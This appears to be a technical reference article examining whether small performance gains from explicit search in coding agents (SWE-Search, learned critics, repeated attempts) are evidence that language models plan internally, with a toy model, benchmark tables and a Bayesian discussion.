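# Do small gains from explicit search show that frontier coding agents plan internally?

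## The inference and what a small search gain can mean

A coding agent is a language model (a neural network that generates text) that works on a software task by issuing commands and edits and reading their results. The software around the model, its scaffold, supplies tools and prompts and controls how often the model runs. Most scaffolds let the agent take one action at a time. Some add search, which means they generate several candidate actions, or several complete attempts at the task, score them and keep the best. When search adds little to a strong model's performance, one explanation is that the model already looks ahead by itself. There are other explanations, and the better they fit, the weaker the evidence a small gain provides for internal planning.

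### One bug, two scaffolds

In an invented example, a Python library has a function that reads durations, and it turns "1h30" into 60 minutes instead of 90. The bug is in a helper that splits the text into numbers and units. A second function, which reads time intervals, calls the same helper. The agent gets the bug report and the code, and its fix is graded on tests it has not seen, including one that reads an interval.

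In a reactive loop, the agent takes one action, sees the result and chooses the next, and the scaffold does not compare what alternative actions would lead to. For example, the agent calls the function and gets 60, opens the file, makes an edit, calls the function again, gets 90 and submits. An attempt is one complete run of this loop, from first action to submission. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) defines the loop formally. At each step, the agent has a history of its actions and what it has observed, samples one action from the model's probabilities given that history, and adds the result to the history.

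Explicit search is a procedure outside the model that generates several actions or attempts, scores them and keeps the best. Suppose the model could either add a special case for "1h30" to the duration function or repair the shared helper. In the simplest search that Zainullina and colleagues describe, the scaffold samples several candidate edits such as these, a second model scores each one, and the scaffold applies only the highest-scoring edit. The score is a value estimate, a prediction of how likely the task is to succeed from a given state or after a given action. The second model makes this prediction without running the edits. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model first predicts the result of each candidate action and the agent then chooses among the predicted results. With five candidates, this costs seven times as much as the plain loop. The search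 gain is the rise in success rate when explicit search is added to the same model on the same tasks.

### The argument in steps

Lookahead means judging an action by what is expected to follow from it before committing to it. The inference then runs:

1. Explicit search supplies lookahead to an agent that otherwise works in a reactive loop.
2. Explicit search adds little to the success rate of strong models.
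3. So strong models already have lookahead inside.

The third step follows from the first two only if the tasks reward lookahead and the search is good enough to provide it. Otherwise, the gain would be small for any agent, whether or not it plans internally.

The first step of the inference is also weaker than it looks, because not all explicit search involves lookahead. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) distinguishes lookahead, which scores an action by simulating what follows it, from beam search, which keeps several partial solutions but ranks them by the total score of the steps already taken. Beam search can therefore add little simply because it provides no lookahead. Choosing the best of several finished attempts isn't lookahead either, since it scores results that already exist.

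"Inside" could also mean several things. In internal planning, a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word) represent later steps or outcomes, and the present choice changes because of them. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar idea, in which computations are arranged so that near-term actions serve longer-term objectives. In the example, the activations would represent that intervals also pass through the helper, and the agent would edit the helper for that reason. In written planning, the model compares future courses of action in its chain of thought, the text it writes for itself before it acts. It might write, "if I patch only the duration function, intervals stay broken". Not all written reasoning qualifies as planning. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* treats a step-by-step reasoning agent as greedy, meaning that it takes whatever looks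 best at the current step.

Reactive correction involves no foresight. The agent patches the duration function, runs the library's own tests, sees an interval come out wrong and only then repairs the helper. The submitted fix can be identical in all of these cases.

Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is about systems that do what he calls agentic planning, meaning that they use a model of the world to make plans that serve their objectives, and carry those plans out. If small gains from search showed that coding agents plan internally, those gains would be evidence that current systems meet one of the conditions his argument depends on.

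### A toy model of one choice

The following model, an illustration created for this reference, reduces a task to a single choice between a better kind of action (repair the helper) and a worse one (add the special case).

Without search, the agent picks the better action with probability $p$. Let $a$ be the chance of solving the task after the worse action and $a + D$ the chance after the better one, so that $D$ measures how much the choice matters. The success rate without search is

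$$a + pD.$$

Search draws two independent samples from the same agent. Both are better actions with probability $p^2$, and both are worse with probability $(1-p)^2$; in either case there is nothing to choose between. They differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and then a ranker picks the better one with probability $q$. With search, the agent therefore takes the better action with probability

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)q.$$

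Subtracting $p$ gives the improvement. Since $p^2 - p = -p(1-p)$,

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)q - p = 2p(1-p)q - p(1-p) = p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

Each extra better choice is worth $D$, so

$$\text{search gain} = p(1-p)(2q-1)D.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the agent is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong. The factor $2q-1$ measures how much better the ranker is than chance. It is zero at $q = 0.5$ and negative below that, where search makes results worse.

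The first two factors have a counterpart in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which studies a knockout tournament between candidate answers. The paper proves that each round raises the probability of holding a correct answer by at least $(2q-1)(p-p^2)$, provided that the samples are independent and the comparisons beat chance. The result concerns whole answers, each correct or incorrect, so it has no counterpart to $D$.

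If $p = 0.6$, $q = 0.9$ and $D = 0.5$, the gain is $0.24 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.096$, or 9.6 percentage points. The other rows of the table change one number each.

| What changes | $p$ | $q$ | $D$ | Search gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.6 |
| The agent is reliably right | 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| The agent is reliably wrong | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
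| The ranker is poor | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| The choice hardly matters | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 1.2 |

The inference assumes the explanation in the second row, but the gain alone is not enough to distinguish that row from the three below it. The overall success rate would often reveal an agent that is reliably wrong, but it is much less useful for determining whether a small gain reflects a good agent, a poor ranker or an easy choice.

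### Poor rankers and forgiving tasks

Values of $q$ not far above one half are realistic, at least for older models. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured almost exactly this quantity, the rate at which a model scores a correct program above an incorrect one. For translating questions into database queries, the rate ranged from about 45% for a small open model to about 77% for GPT-4-Turbo. With $p$ and $D$ as in the starting case, those two rates correspond to a loss of 1.3 points and a gain of 6.4 points. They also found that tree search, which expands partial solutions step by step, needed a scorer with roughly 90% accuracy before it clearly beat ranking finished programs. A current ranker may well do better than these outdated models, but its accuracy has to be measured before a small gain can be taken as evidence about the agent.

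The size of $D$ depends on the task as much as on the agent. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) shows this with a player that knows the exact probabilities and takes steps to gather information before it answers. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, this player reached 98.4% accuracy when it chose its steps by lookahead and 24.2% when it took random legal steps. In three simple tabletop games, it reached 100% either way. An experiment on the tabletop games alone would find no gain from lookahead, for reasons unrelated to the player's own abilities.

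Coding agents can also shrink $D$ by repairing their mistakes. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, calls them "brute force tools" and says they can usually recover from early errors because they run in a loop. His examples of suitable problems include a failing test. Suppose that repairing the helper leads to success 80% of the time, and that the special case would lead to success 30% of the time if the agent never revisited that choice, so $D = 0.5$. If the agent detects and reverses 88% of the damage from the worse choice, success after that choice rises to 74% and $D$ falls to 0.06, the value in the last row of the table, without any foresight.

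Search also has less room to improve results when agents already solve most of a benchmark's tasks. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper* reports that the agent Devin solved 13.86% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, in 2024, and that agents routinely completed more than 80% in 2025. If search solved one in ten of the tasks an agent would otherwise fail, it would add 8.6 percentage points at Devin's success rate and 2 points at 80%. Search would solve the same share of failed tasks in both years, but the smaller gain in 2025 would look like evidence that the stronger model no longer needed search.

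### Where a high p can come from

An experimenter may rule out the poor ranker, the forgiving task and the ceiling, and find that the agent does choose well nearly every time. The formula still wouldn't show how the agent achieves that value of $p$.

Lookahead can come from written planning as well as internal planning. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, attributes first-try reliability to reasoning effort, on observational evidence. That is consistent with an agent doing useful work in its chain of thought before the scaffold has anything to search over. In that case, some lookahead may well happen in text, and step 3 of the inference would be wrong to place it "inside" the model if that means in the activations.

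The third source is learned habit. An agent trained on many repairs may have learned to fix the helper when two functions share a faulty one. It can apply this rule without representing anything that happens afterwards, much like pulling a hand off a hot stove, Carlsmith's example of behaviour that looks more like a reflex than an executed plan. Training can even produce such habits from search. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes how developers use search to find good chains of reasoning and then train models on them. This moves the benefit of the search into the model's weights, but it doesn't settle whether the model has learned a procedure for planning or a large stock of good first moves.

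Search has also produced a small gain outside language models, in MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game or control task and searches over it. MuZero's training teaches a policy network to reproduce the choices that the search makes. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) compared trained agents with and without search at test time, and found that search raised normalised score by only 7.4 percentage points. Their explanation is that search helps mostly during training, and that many popular environments may not demand sophisticated reasoning. They did not test whether the policy network was planning internally, and they did not conclude that it was.

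They also found that search could severely hurt performance. When they replaced MuZero's usual search with one that expands every action in turn, performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator of the environment. They attribute this to value estimates being least accurate for actions that the policy rarely took. Something similar could plausibly happen with a strong coding agent. As the agent improves, it takes fewer bad actions for a ranker to learn from, so $q$ might fall as $p$ rises.

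### What the model leaves out

Real searches often draw more than two samples. Repeating the two-sample step as a knockout among eight candidates gains 19.0 points in the starting case, 6.6 for the reliably wrong agent, 3.5 for the agent with the poor ranker, 2.3 for the agent facing the unimportant choice, and 1.5 for the reliably right agent. Cases that were indistinguishable at two samples begin to separate, so a curve of gain against number of candidates is more informative than a single figure. The separation is still modest, given that a single run of 500 tasks at a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

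Deeper search is missing as well. Some actions help only in combination with a later one, and a one-step search finds them only if its value estimates already account for the later action.

The independence of the two samples is a strong assumption, because a model that has misread the bug report will probably misread it the same way in its second sample. Averaging results over tasks creates the same problem. An agent that is right 97% of the time on three tasks in five, and 3% of the time on the others, has an average $p$ of about 0.6, but search adds only 1.2 points to its score, rather than the 9.6 it would add if $p$ were 0.6 on every task. So $p$ has to be estimated separately for each task.

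The toy model's most important omission is probably the number of steps. Zainullina and colleagues note that an agent which makes 80% of its decisions correctly may complete a task of $T$ steps with probability as low as $0.8^T$, about 11% for ten steps, depending on how well it corrects itself. If a task in the toy model has ten independent steps that must all go right, an agent with $p = 0.97$ succeeds 74% of the time. Two-sample search with $q = 0.9$ raises the success rate to 0.993 per step and 93% for the whole task, a gain of about 20 points even though the agent had little room to improve at each step. This supports the inference on long tasks where mistakes are permanent and the ranker is known to be good. On those tasks, a small gain means that the agent is either extremely reliable at every step or so unreliable that search barely helps, and its success rate distinguishes the two.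 On tasks where the agent can undo its mistakes, errors do not compound, so the inference loses this support. Dependence between steps complicates both cases, because an early choice can change how hard and how important later ones are.

### How much a small gain should move anyone

Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis predicts it better than the alternatives do. In odds form,

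$$\frac{P(\text{planning} \mid \text{small gain})}{P(\text{no planning} \mid \text{small gain})} = \frac{P(\text{planning})}{P(\text{no planning})} \times \frac{P(\text{small gain} \mid \text{planning})}{P(\text{small gain} \mid \text{no planning})},$$

where "planning" means internal planning. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Its top is below one, because an agent can plan internally and still plan badly enough for an outside ranker to help. Its bottom is an average over the rivals (poor value estimates, forgiving tasks, reactive correction, written planning, habit), weighted by how plausible each one is for the agent and benchmark at hand.

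If an agent that plans internally would show a small gain 90% of the time, and one that doesn't would show it 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Seeing a small gain should then move someone from 50% to 60% confidence that the agent plans internally. If agents that don't plan internally would show a small gain only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9 and the same person should move to 90%. An experimenter can raise the ratio by measuring the ranker's accuracy and by choosing tasks where scores are well below the ceiling and early mistakes are hard to undo. Those steps address the alternative explanations that work through $q$ and $D$, but not a habit that produces the same $p$ as internal planning on the same tasks. The toy model gives a likelihood ratio of exactly one between that habit and internal planning, so separating them requires either using tasks unfamiliar enough for the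 habit to fail or examining the activations.

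## SWE-Search: tree search on SWE-bench Lite

Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024) built *SWE-Search*, a tree search around a coding agent, and ran the agent with and without it on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench that concentrates on self-contained bug fixes. This comparison measures the gain from search directly. The five models they tested are old now, and the best solved only about a quarter of the issues without search. The experiment is useful as a historical starting point, and because the paper reports enough detail to examine where the gain came from.

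### How the search works

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree in which each node is a state and each edge is an action that leads from one state to the next. It repeats four steps:

1. Selection: the algorithm picks a node to extend. It prefers nodes with good scores but makes some allowance for neglected ones.
2. Expansion: the agent takes a new action from that node, which creates a child node.
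3. Evaluation: the algorithm scores the new state. In board games, it often does this by playing the game out to the end.
4. Backup: the algorithm passes the score up to the nodes above.

The fourth step adds lookahead by making the value of an early action depend on what happened after it. Wei and colleagues consider the method well suited to language models because it can work with scores that are noisy or even available only for finished solutions.

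A coding agent changes files as it works, so the search has to undo those changes to return to an earlier state. SWE-Search does this by committing every change to git, a version-control system. Each node records its commit and the parts of the code in the model's context. In the duration bug from the previous section, the search could add the special case for "1h30", score the result, then restore the commit from before that edit and repair the helper instead.

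To choose where to continue, SWE-Search computes a number for each action in each state and takes the highest:

$$v + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}} + b\,e^{-k(d-1)} - g\sqrt{d}.$$

$v$ is the value estimate. In the second term, $N$ counts visits to the state and $n$ counts how often the search took this action there, so the term is larger for actions the search has tried less often. The first two terms are standard. Antoniades and colleagues added the other two, which depend on the node's depth $d$ in the tree. The third term is a bonus that is largest near the root, which favors trying different approaches early. The fourth is a penalty on very long branches. The constants $C$, $b$, $k$ and $g$ set the weights, and a separate rule abandons a branch after several low scores in a row.

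Suppose the search has visited the special case three times, with an average value of 60, and the helper repair once, with a value of 50. Both are at the same depth, so the last two terms cancel. With the default $C = 1.41$, the second term is 0.96 for the special case and 1.66 for the helper repair. If the values were scaled to 0.6 and 0.5, the helper repair would score 2.16 and the special case 1.56, so the search would try the helper repair again. But SWE-Search's value estimates run from −100 to 100, and on that scale the special case scores 60.96 and the helper repair 51.66, so the search chooses the special case. The paper mentions no rescaling, and its default settings set the threshold for a "high-value" node at 55, which suggests that the raw scores enter the formula. If so, the second term did very little to promote less-visited actions, and the search mostly followed its value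 estimates and depth terms.

A language model supplies those estimates. It reads the history up to and including the latest action, along with any test results, and writes a short explanation and a score. The search uses this score instead of running each attempt to the end. Many of the criteria in the model's prompts concern what has already happened, such as whether a code search was well aimed, an edit introduced a syntax error, or the agent is repeating itself.

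The search tries at most three actions from any node (the paper's list of default settings gives five) and stops after 100 iterations. It can produce several finished solutions, and up to five of them go to a debate, in which copies of the model argue for the solution they favour and a judge makes the final choice.

### The results

The baseline is the same agent without tree search. It has the same tools, including one that runs the repository's tests, so the comparison keeps the model and most of the scaffold fixed.

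| Model | Without search (%) | With search (%) | Search gain (points) | Rise over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7 | 31.0 | 5.3 | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.0 | 17.0 | 4.0 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0 | 24.7 | 6.7 | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 4.7 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.6 | 17.7 | 4.1 | 30% |

Antoniades and colleagues summarise this as a 23% relative improvement. They appear to have divided each gain by the score after search. For GPT-4o they report 17%, which is $5.3/31.0$, while dividing by the baseline gives $5.3/25.7$, or 21%. The average improvement over baseline across the five models is about 30%, so 23% is too low.

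The paper also reports Llama's score with search inconsistently. Two tables give 17.7% and another gives 21.0%. The higher figure is also DeepSeek's score, so it may be a copying error. If it is right, Llama's gain was 7.4 points.

Five models are too few to establish whether search helps stronger models less, and any apparent trend depends on how the gain is measured. GPT-4o had the highest baseline and the smallest relative rise, but its gain in points was the second largest of the five. Its gain was also the second largest as a share of the tasks that the plain agent failed, at 7.1% against 8.2% for Qwen. Its search cost 14 times as much as a plain run, while the other models' searches cost about five times as much.

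### What the gain consists of

Some of the gain comes from choosing well among finished solutions. When at least one candidate was correct, the value estimates picked out a correct one 73% of the time on average, and the debate did so 84% of the time. Across the five models, the search produced at least one correct solution for about 25.5% of tasks. Multiplying these averages gives a success rate of 18.6% with the value estimates making the final choice and 21.4% with the debate, against a baseline average of 17.3%. This estimate is rough (the actual average with search was 22.3%), but it suggests that the debate accounts for nearly 3 points of the 5-point average gain. That part of the gain isn't lookahead, because the debate chooses among finished patches.

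The search also relies heavily on written feedback. When it returns to an earlier node, the agent gets the value estimator's explanation of what went wrong on the previous branch. Antoniades and colleagues report that the tasks only the searching agent solved were often solved this way. They also found that without feedback the agent tended to take very similar actions when it returned to a node, so branching alone produced few distinct options. They did not report a success rate with feedback switched off, so we don't know how many points it added.

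The main example in SWE-Search is an issue in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, with Qwen2.5-72B as the model. The agent edited the code, ran some tests, which passed, and declared the task finished. The value estimator had no access to the hidden tests that decide the grade, but it gave the finished state a low score because the agent's tests might have missed some cases. The search then went back to the parent node with this criticism. The agent wrote new tests, which failed, and made further edits that resolved the issue.

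The search in this example was reactive correction, because it responded to code the agent had already written. It never compared what two possible edits would lead to and chose between them on that basis. It did look ahead in a limited sense, since it could run a branch, see the result and go back before submitting, and the low score was a prediction that the patch would fail. But the help came from a review step that called for more tests, and a reactive loop with the same step at the end could have done the same thing without a tree. A model that benefits from this kind of correction may or may not be able to plan.

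Tree search also got agents out of loops. In a Django example (Django is a web framework), the plain agent kept writing faulty tests that returned errors, while the value estimator detected this kind of repetition and stopped the branch early. Again, a stronger agent that rarely gets stuck would gain less from this, even if it looked no further ahead.

### Plain repeated attempts

A search that uses five times the resources of a plain attempt should at least outperform five plain attempts. Antoniades and colleagues made this comparison for four models. They counted a task as solved by the plain agent if any of five separate runs solved it, and as solved by the search if any of up to five solutions from a single run was correct.

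| Model | One plain attempt (%) | Any of five plain attempts (%) | Any solution from search (%) | Solution chosen by search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.0 | 17.0 | 22.3 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0 | 22.3 | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.6 | 21.7 | 22.3 | 17.7 |

The fair comparison is between the third and fourth columns, since both assume a perfect final choice. The search's advantage is 5.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, 3.4 for Qwen, 1.3 for DeepSeek and 0.6 for Llama, which is two tasks out of 300. On average, going from one plain attempt to five adds 5.5 points and replacing the five attempts with a search adds another 2.7, so repetition alone gives about two thirds of the improvement. The remaining 2.7 points can't all be attributed to lookahead, because the searching agent had written feedback and the repeated attempts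 did not. Nobody ran the debate on the plain attempts, so it is unclear how much of the gain in the first table would have come from choosing well among them.

There is no such control for GPT-4o. Antoniades and colleagues cite the expense, although by their figures five plain runs would have cost about \$204, compared with \$576 for the search. *DARS* (Aggarwal, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough substitute by comparing published results from several systems. MASAI, another GPT-4o agent, went from 23% with one attempt to 35% with any of five independent attempts, while SWE-Search went from 25.7% to 34.0%. The scaffolds differ, but this comparison gives no reason to think that tree search did better than repeated attempts for GPT-4o.

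SWE-Search only weakly supports the inference that small gains from search show internal planning. Search added 4 to 7 points, which is small in absolute terms but substantial relative to the agents' low starting scores. Only part of that gain came from lookahead, so its size is a poor measure of how much lookahead the models lacked. A future agent could show a smaller gain simply because it tests its own patches more thoroughly.

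### Later tree searches on stronger models

SWE-Search is difficult to rerun on a current agent. Its value estimator depends on prompts for a fixed set of tools, while modern agents write their own shell commands, as *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) points out.

*SE-Agent* (2025) reports a rerun of SWE-Search with newer models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-Search solved 47.4%, compared with 40.6% for an agent without search. But the agent without search was SWE-agent, a different scaffold from the one SWE-Search uses, and that difference can matter more than the search. Aggarwal and colleagues list Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 23.0% on SWE-bench Lite in SWE-agent and 38.3% in Moatless, the scaffold family SWE-Search is built on, with no tree search in either.

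DARS finishes an attempt, then returns to selected decisions and tries alternatives, using the record of the earlier attempt. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.7% to 47.0% on SWE-bench Lite, at 7.6 times the cost. A separate reviewer model chose the final patch, and changing only the reviewer moved the result between 35.7% and 47.0%, so much of this large improvement depends on how the patch is selected.

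The newest of these systems, *TreeFlex* by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), lets the model choose which saved state to resume. On SWE-bench Verified, a trained model with 9 billion parameters solved 54.9% of tasks, against 43.3% for a rival system that delegates work to temporary branches. The software comparison did not include a plain reactive loop, and the model is small. Training raised the success rate from 51.1% to 54.9% while the share of runs that returned to an earlier state fell from 43.0% to 12.2%, which is evidence against branching as the source of the gain.

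Ding and Zhang come closest to isolating branching on a strong model. They gave Gemini 3 Pro ten attempts per task, either all from scratch or with about half of the later ones resuming from the middle of an earlier attempt. Both conditions used the same procedure to pick the final patch. Resuming raised the success rate from 75.4% to 75.6% in one scaffold and from 75.6% to 75.8% in another, a gain of one task in 500 each time. It also cut costs by 17% and 12%. This suggests that branching adds almost nothing to the success rate of repeated attempts here. The result doesn't test lookahead, because the method chooses where to resume by looking for rarely visited files and long stretches of reasoning, and doesn't predict which branch will succeed.

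None of these experiments isolates the effect of lookahead on a strong coding model. An experiment that did would run the same agent in two conditions, with equal compute, the same feedback and the same final selector. The agent would choose its actions by their predicted consequences in only one of the conditions.

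## Ranking actions with a learned value estimate

Zainullina and colleagues came closer to that experiment by comparing a coding agent with and without a trained ranker that chose among candidate actions at every step. The ranker returned only scores, so the agent got no written criticism of the kind that helped SWE-Search. The agent also never went back to an earlier state. If search adds little to coding agents because the value estimates are poor, a better ranker should produce a larger gain for the same agent on the same tasks.

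### Why a container rules out tree search

Coding agents usually work inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and running programs. SWE-Search returned to earlier states by restoring files with git, which doesn't reset the running programs. In the duration example, the agent might edit the helper and then start a test server in the background. Restoring the files undoes the edit, but the server keeps running and may still have the edited helper in memory.

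The tool CRIU can save and restore running processes, but Zainullina and colleagues argue that it isn't reliable enough here because it can't guarantee consistent copies of shared memory or of the channels processes use to communicate. Restored processes can also get new process IDs and lose their links to their parent processes. The alternative is to start a fresh container and repeat every action so far. This is slow when the actions include compiling code or running tests, and it can end in a different state because some results depend on the clock, process timing or outside systems.

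They call an environment non-serializable if no procedure can save its state at an arbitrary point and restore it later. They accept that restoring only the files can help, but expect it to fail on tasks involving race conditions (bugs that depend on which process runs first) or outside systems that keep their own state.

### One-step lookahead

Their method applies the simple search from the duration example at every step of an attempt. The agent proposes $K$ candidate actions, a second model called the critic scores them, and the scaffold executes the highest-scoring one.

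The critic scores the candidates before any of them runs, so there is nothing to undo. It has to predict outcomes that it never observes. The quantity it estimates is

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{m} r \mid s, a\right],$$

where $s$ is the history, $a$ is the candidate action, $r$ is 1 if the attempt eventually solves the task and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is the number of steps that follow $a$. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later success worth less. The expectation assumes that the agent carries on by itself after $a$, so the value of a bad edit already includes the agent's chances of repairing it.

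Zainullina and colleagues collected the training data in repeated rounds. In each round, the current agent attempted about 6,500 issues from 2,500 Python repositories. They used tests to label each attempt a success or a failure, then fine-tuned the agent on some of the successes. The rounds produced 80,000 attempts and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download). To build the critic, they took another open-weights model, LLaMA 3.1-70B, and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number at the end of each action.

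The final result of an attempt is a noisy label for any one action, since a good early action may precede a later blunder. They therefore trained the critic with a method called TD($\lambda$), which mixes the final result with the critic's own later estimates. When the reward comes only at the end, the training target for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) + \lambda\,G_{t+1}\right],$$

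and the target for the last action is $r$. With $\lambda = 1$, only the final result counts. With $\lambda = 0$, the target is just the discounted estimate for the next action. The best value was 0.7.

Some of the gain from lookahead may come from actions that help the agent correct itself later. As the discount factor $\gamma$ approached 1, the success rate rose and attempts became longer, and a manual reading of the attempts suggested that the agent was skipping fewer important steps, such as testing or reproducing the issue. This is plausible because, with $\gamma = 0.95$, ten extra steps multiply the value of success by about 0.6, so an accurate critic would score submitting immediately with a 65% chance of success above ten steps of testing that make success certain. In the duration example, the critic could help by scoring "run the interval tests" above "submit", without estimating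 which edit is better.

### Gains from the critic

Zainullina and colleagues tested the method on 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with $K = 4$. They used two stopping rules. Under the default rule, an attempt that crashes or runs out of context counts as it stands. Under the "until submitted" rule, the agent restarts up to ten times until it submits a patch. The table shows success rates with standard errors.

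| Agent | Search | Default (%) | Until submitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen | None | 16.2 ± 1.08 | 22.8 ± 1.05 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Lookahead | 26.8 ± 1.08 | 32.4 ± 0.89 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Best of five attempts | 27.2 ± 0.10 | 32.27 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Both | 36.5 ± 0.11 | 39.95 ± 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | None | 22.0 ± 1.54 | 22.0 ± 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | Lookahead | 27.2 ± 1.20 | 29.2 ± 1.62 |
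| GPT-4o | Best of five attempts | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4o | Both | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Under the second rule, lookahead added 9.6 points for Qwen and 7.2 for GPT-4o, about seven and three times their respective standard errors. These standard errors cover variation between ten runs on the same 50 tasks, but not variation from the choice of tasks. The standard errors for selection among attempts are too small to come from ten fresh repetitions, since each task is worth two points. They probably come from resampling a fixed pool of attempts, which would understate the uncertainty.

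The GPT-4o result is notable because the critic's training data included no GPT-4o attempts. Qwen with $K = 8$ and selection among 15 attempts solved 40.8% of all 500 tasks, a record for open-weights models at the time. A smaller search, with $K = 4$ and ten attempts, had reached 44.07% on the 50-task sample, so the sample was probably a little easier than the full benchmark.

Swapping the critic gives the most direct evidence about rankers. Under the default rule, the Qwen agent gained 4.0 points with a critic built on Qwen2.5-7B, 4.8 with LLaMA 3.1-8B, 6.6 with Qwen2.5-72B and 10.6 with LLaMA 3.1-70B. Zainullina and colleagues tuned the training settings only for the LLaMA 3.1-70B critic, so the comparison between model families isn't fair. But the gain varied by a factor of more than two even though the agent, the tasks and the number of candidates stayed the same. An experimenter with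 only the smallest critic would have greatly underestimated how much better the agent's choices could be.

Even with the best critic, the success rate stopped rising at $K = 8$. Lookahead also raised the average value estimates of attempts that went on to fail. This is expected when a search picks the highest of several noisy scores, because it then favors actions that the critic overrates.

*SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan, 2026) reports an experiment with a newer agent in which ranking actions did not help. With gpt-5-mini on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the plain agent solved 57 and the agent with an action ranker solved 51, a difference that could easily be chance. This is not evidence that gpt-5-mini plans internally, because the ranker barely distinguished success from failure. It learned from hand-written signs of progress, such as opening a relevant file or avoiding repetition, and its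 average score was 0.4894 on tasks the agent solved and 0.4818 on tasks it failed. It also shortened attempts from 15.2 steps to 12.2, whereas the better critics in the earlier experiment made them longer.

### How accurate a ranker tree search needs

One-step lookahead can help even with a mediocre critic, but tree search seems to need a much better one. Chen and colleagues found their threshold of roughly 90% accuracy by simulating rankers of known accuracy. Their models are outdated and the programs are short, but the experimental design is still useful.

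A 13-billion-parameter model wrote database queries, or small Python programs for school mathematics problems. The simulated ranker knew the right answer. With probability $\tau$ it returned the true score $s$, and otherwise it returned $1-s$. If a correct program has a true score of 1 and a wrong one has 0, the ranker puts the correct program ahead with probability $\tau^2$ and ties the two with probability $2\tau(1-\tau)$. Breaking ties at random gives

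$$q = \tau^2 + \tau(1-\tau) = \tau,$$

so $\tau$ is the same quantity as $q$ in the toy model.

They compared three ways of using the ranker. Re-ranking generates several complete programs and keeps the one the ranker scores highest. Iterative correction revises the best program for up to ten rounds. Tree search builds the program one line or clause at a time, completes each partial program several times, and scores a step by its best completion. At $\tau = 0.8$ and below, tree search did worse than both other methods. At 0.9 its performance rose sharply and it began to overtake them. The 90% threshold is therefore the lowest tested value at which tree search had an advantage, and the true crossover could be anywhere between 0.8 and 0.9. Iterative correction usually showed no clear advantage over re-ranking until the ranker was perfect. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long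 as the other methods.

Scoring a step by its best completion probably explains part of this sensitivity. If five completions are all wrong, a ranker with $\tau = 0.9$ gives at least one of them a high score with probability $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. At $\tau = 0.8$ the probability is 67%. This risk recurs at every step of tree search, which may then commit to the wrong branch.

Real rankers did worse than the simulation might suggest. On Spider, a set of database questions, the generator solved 62.3% with no search. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the ranker, re-ranking solved 58.3% and tree search 56.2%. Giving the ranker information on whether each query ran and what it returned raised its pairwise accuracy from 67% to 90%. Re-ranking then solved 67.0% and tree search 66.0%. Both methods now beat the generator alone, but even with a 90% accurate ranker, tree search had no advantage over re-ranking. A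 real ranker may make the same mistake about many similar programs, whereas a simulated ranker's errors are random and independent.

### How well critics judge coding attempts

Wei and colleagues find that tree search works best on tasks with a reliable final check or a very accurate ranker. SWE-bench's hidden tests seem to be a reliable check, but the agent can't run them, so a critic has to predict their result.

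Recent critics are useful for judging finished attempts but still make many errors. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a ranker places a successful attempt above a failed one on the same task. The best version reached 78.3% on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. The ranker was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well behind current models, so higher accuracy is probably possible. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to judge complete attempts and raised its accuracy from 57% to 78%. Labelling every attempt a success would have scored about 66%, because that share of the test attempts succeeded. The trained critic correctly identified 85% of successes but only 64% of failures.

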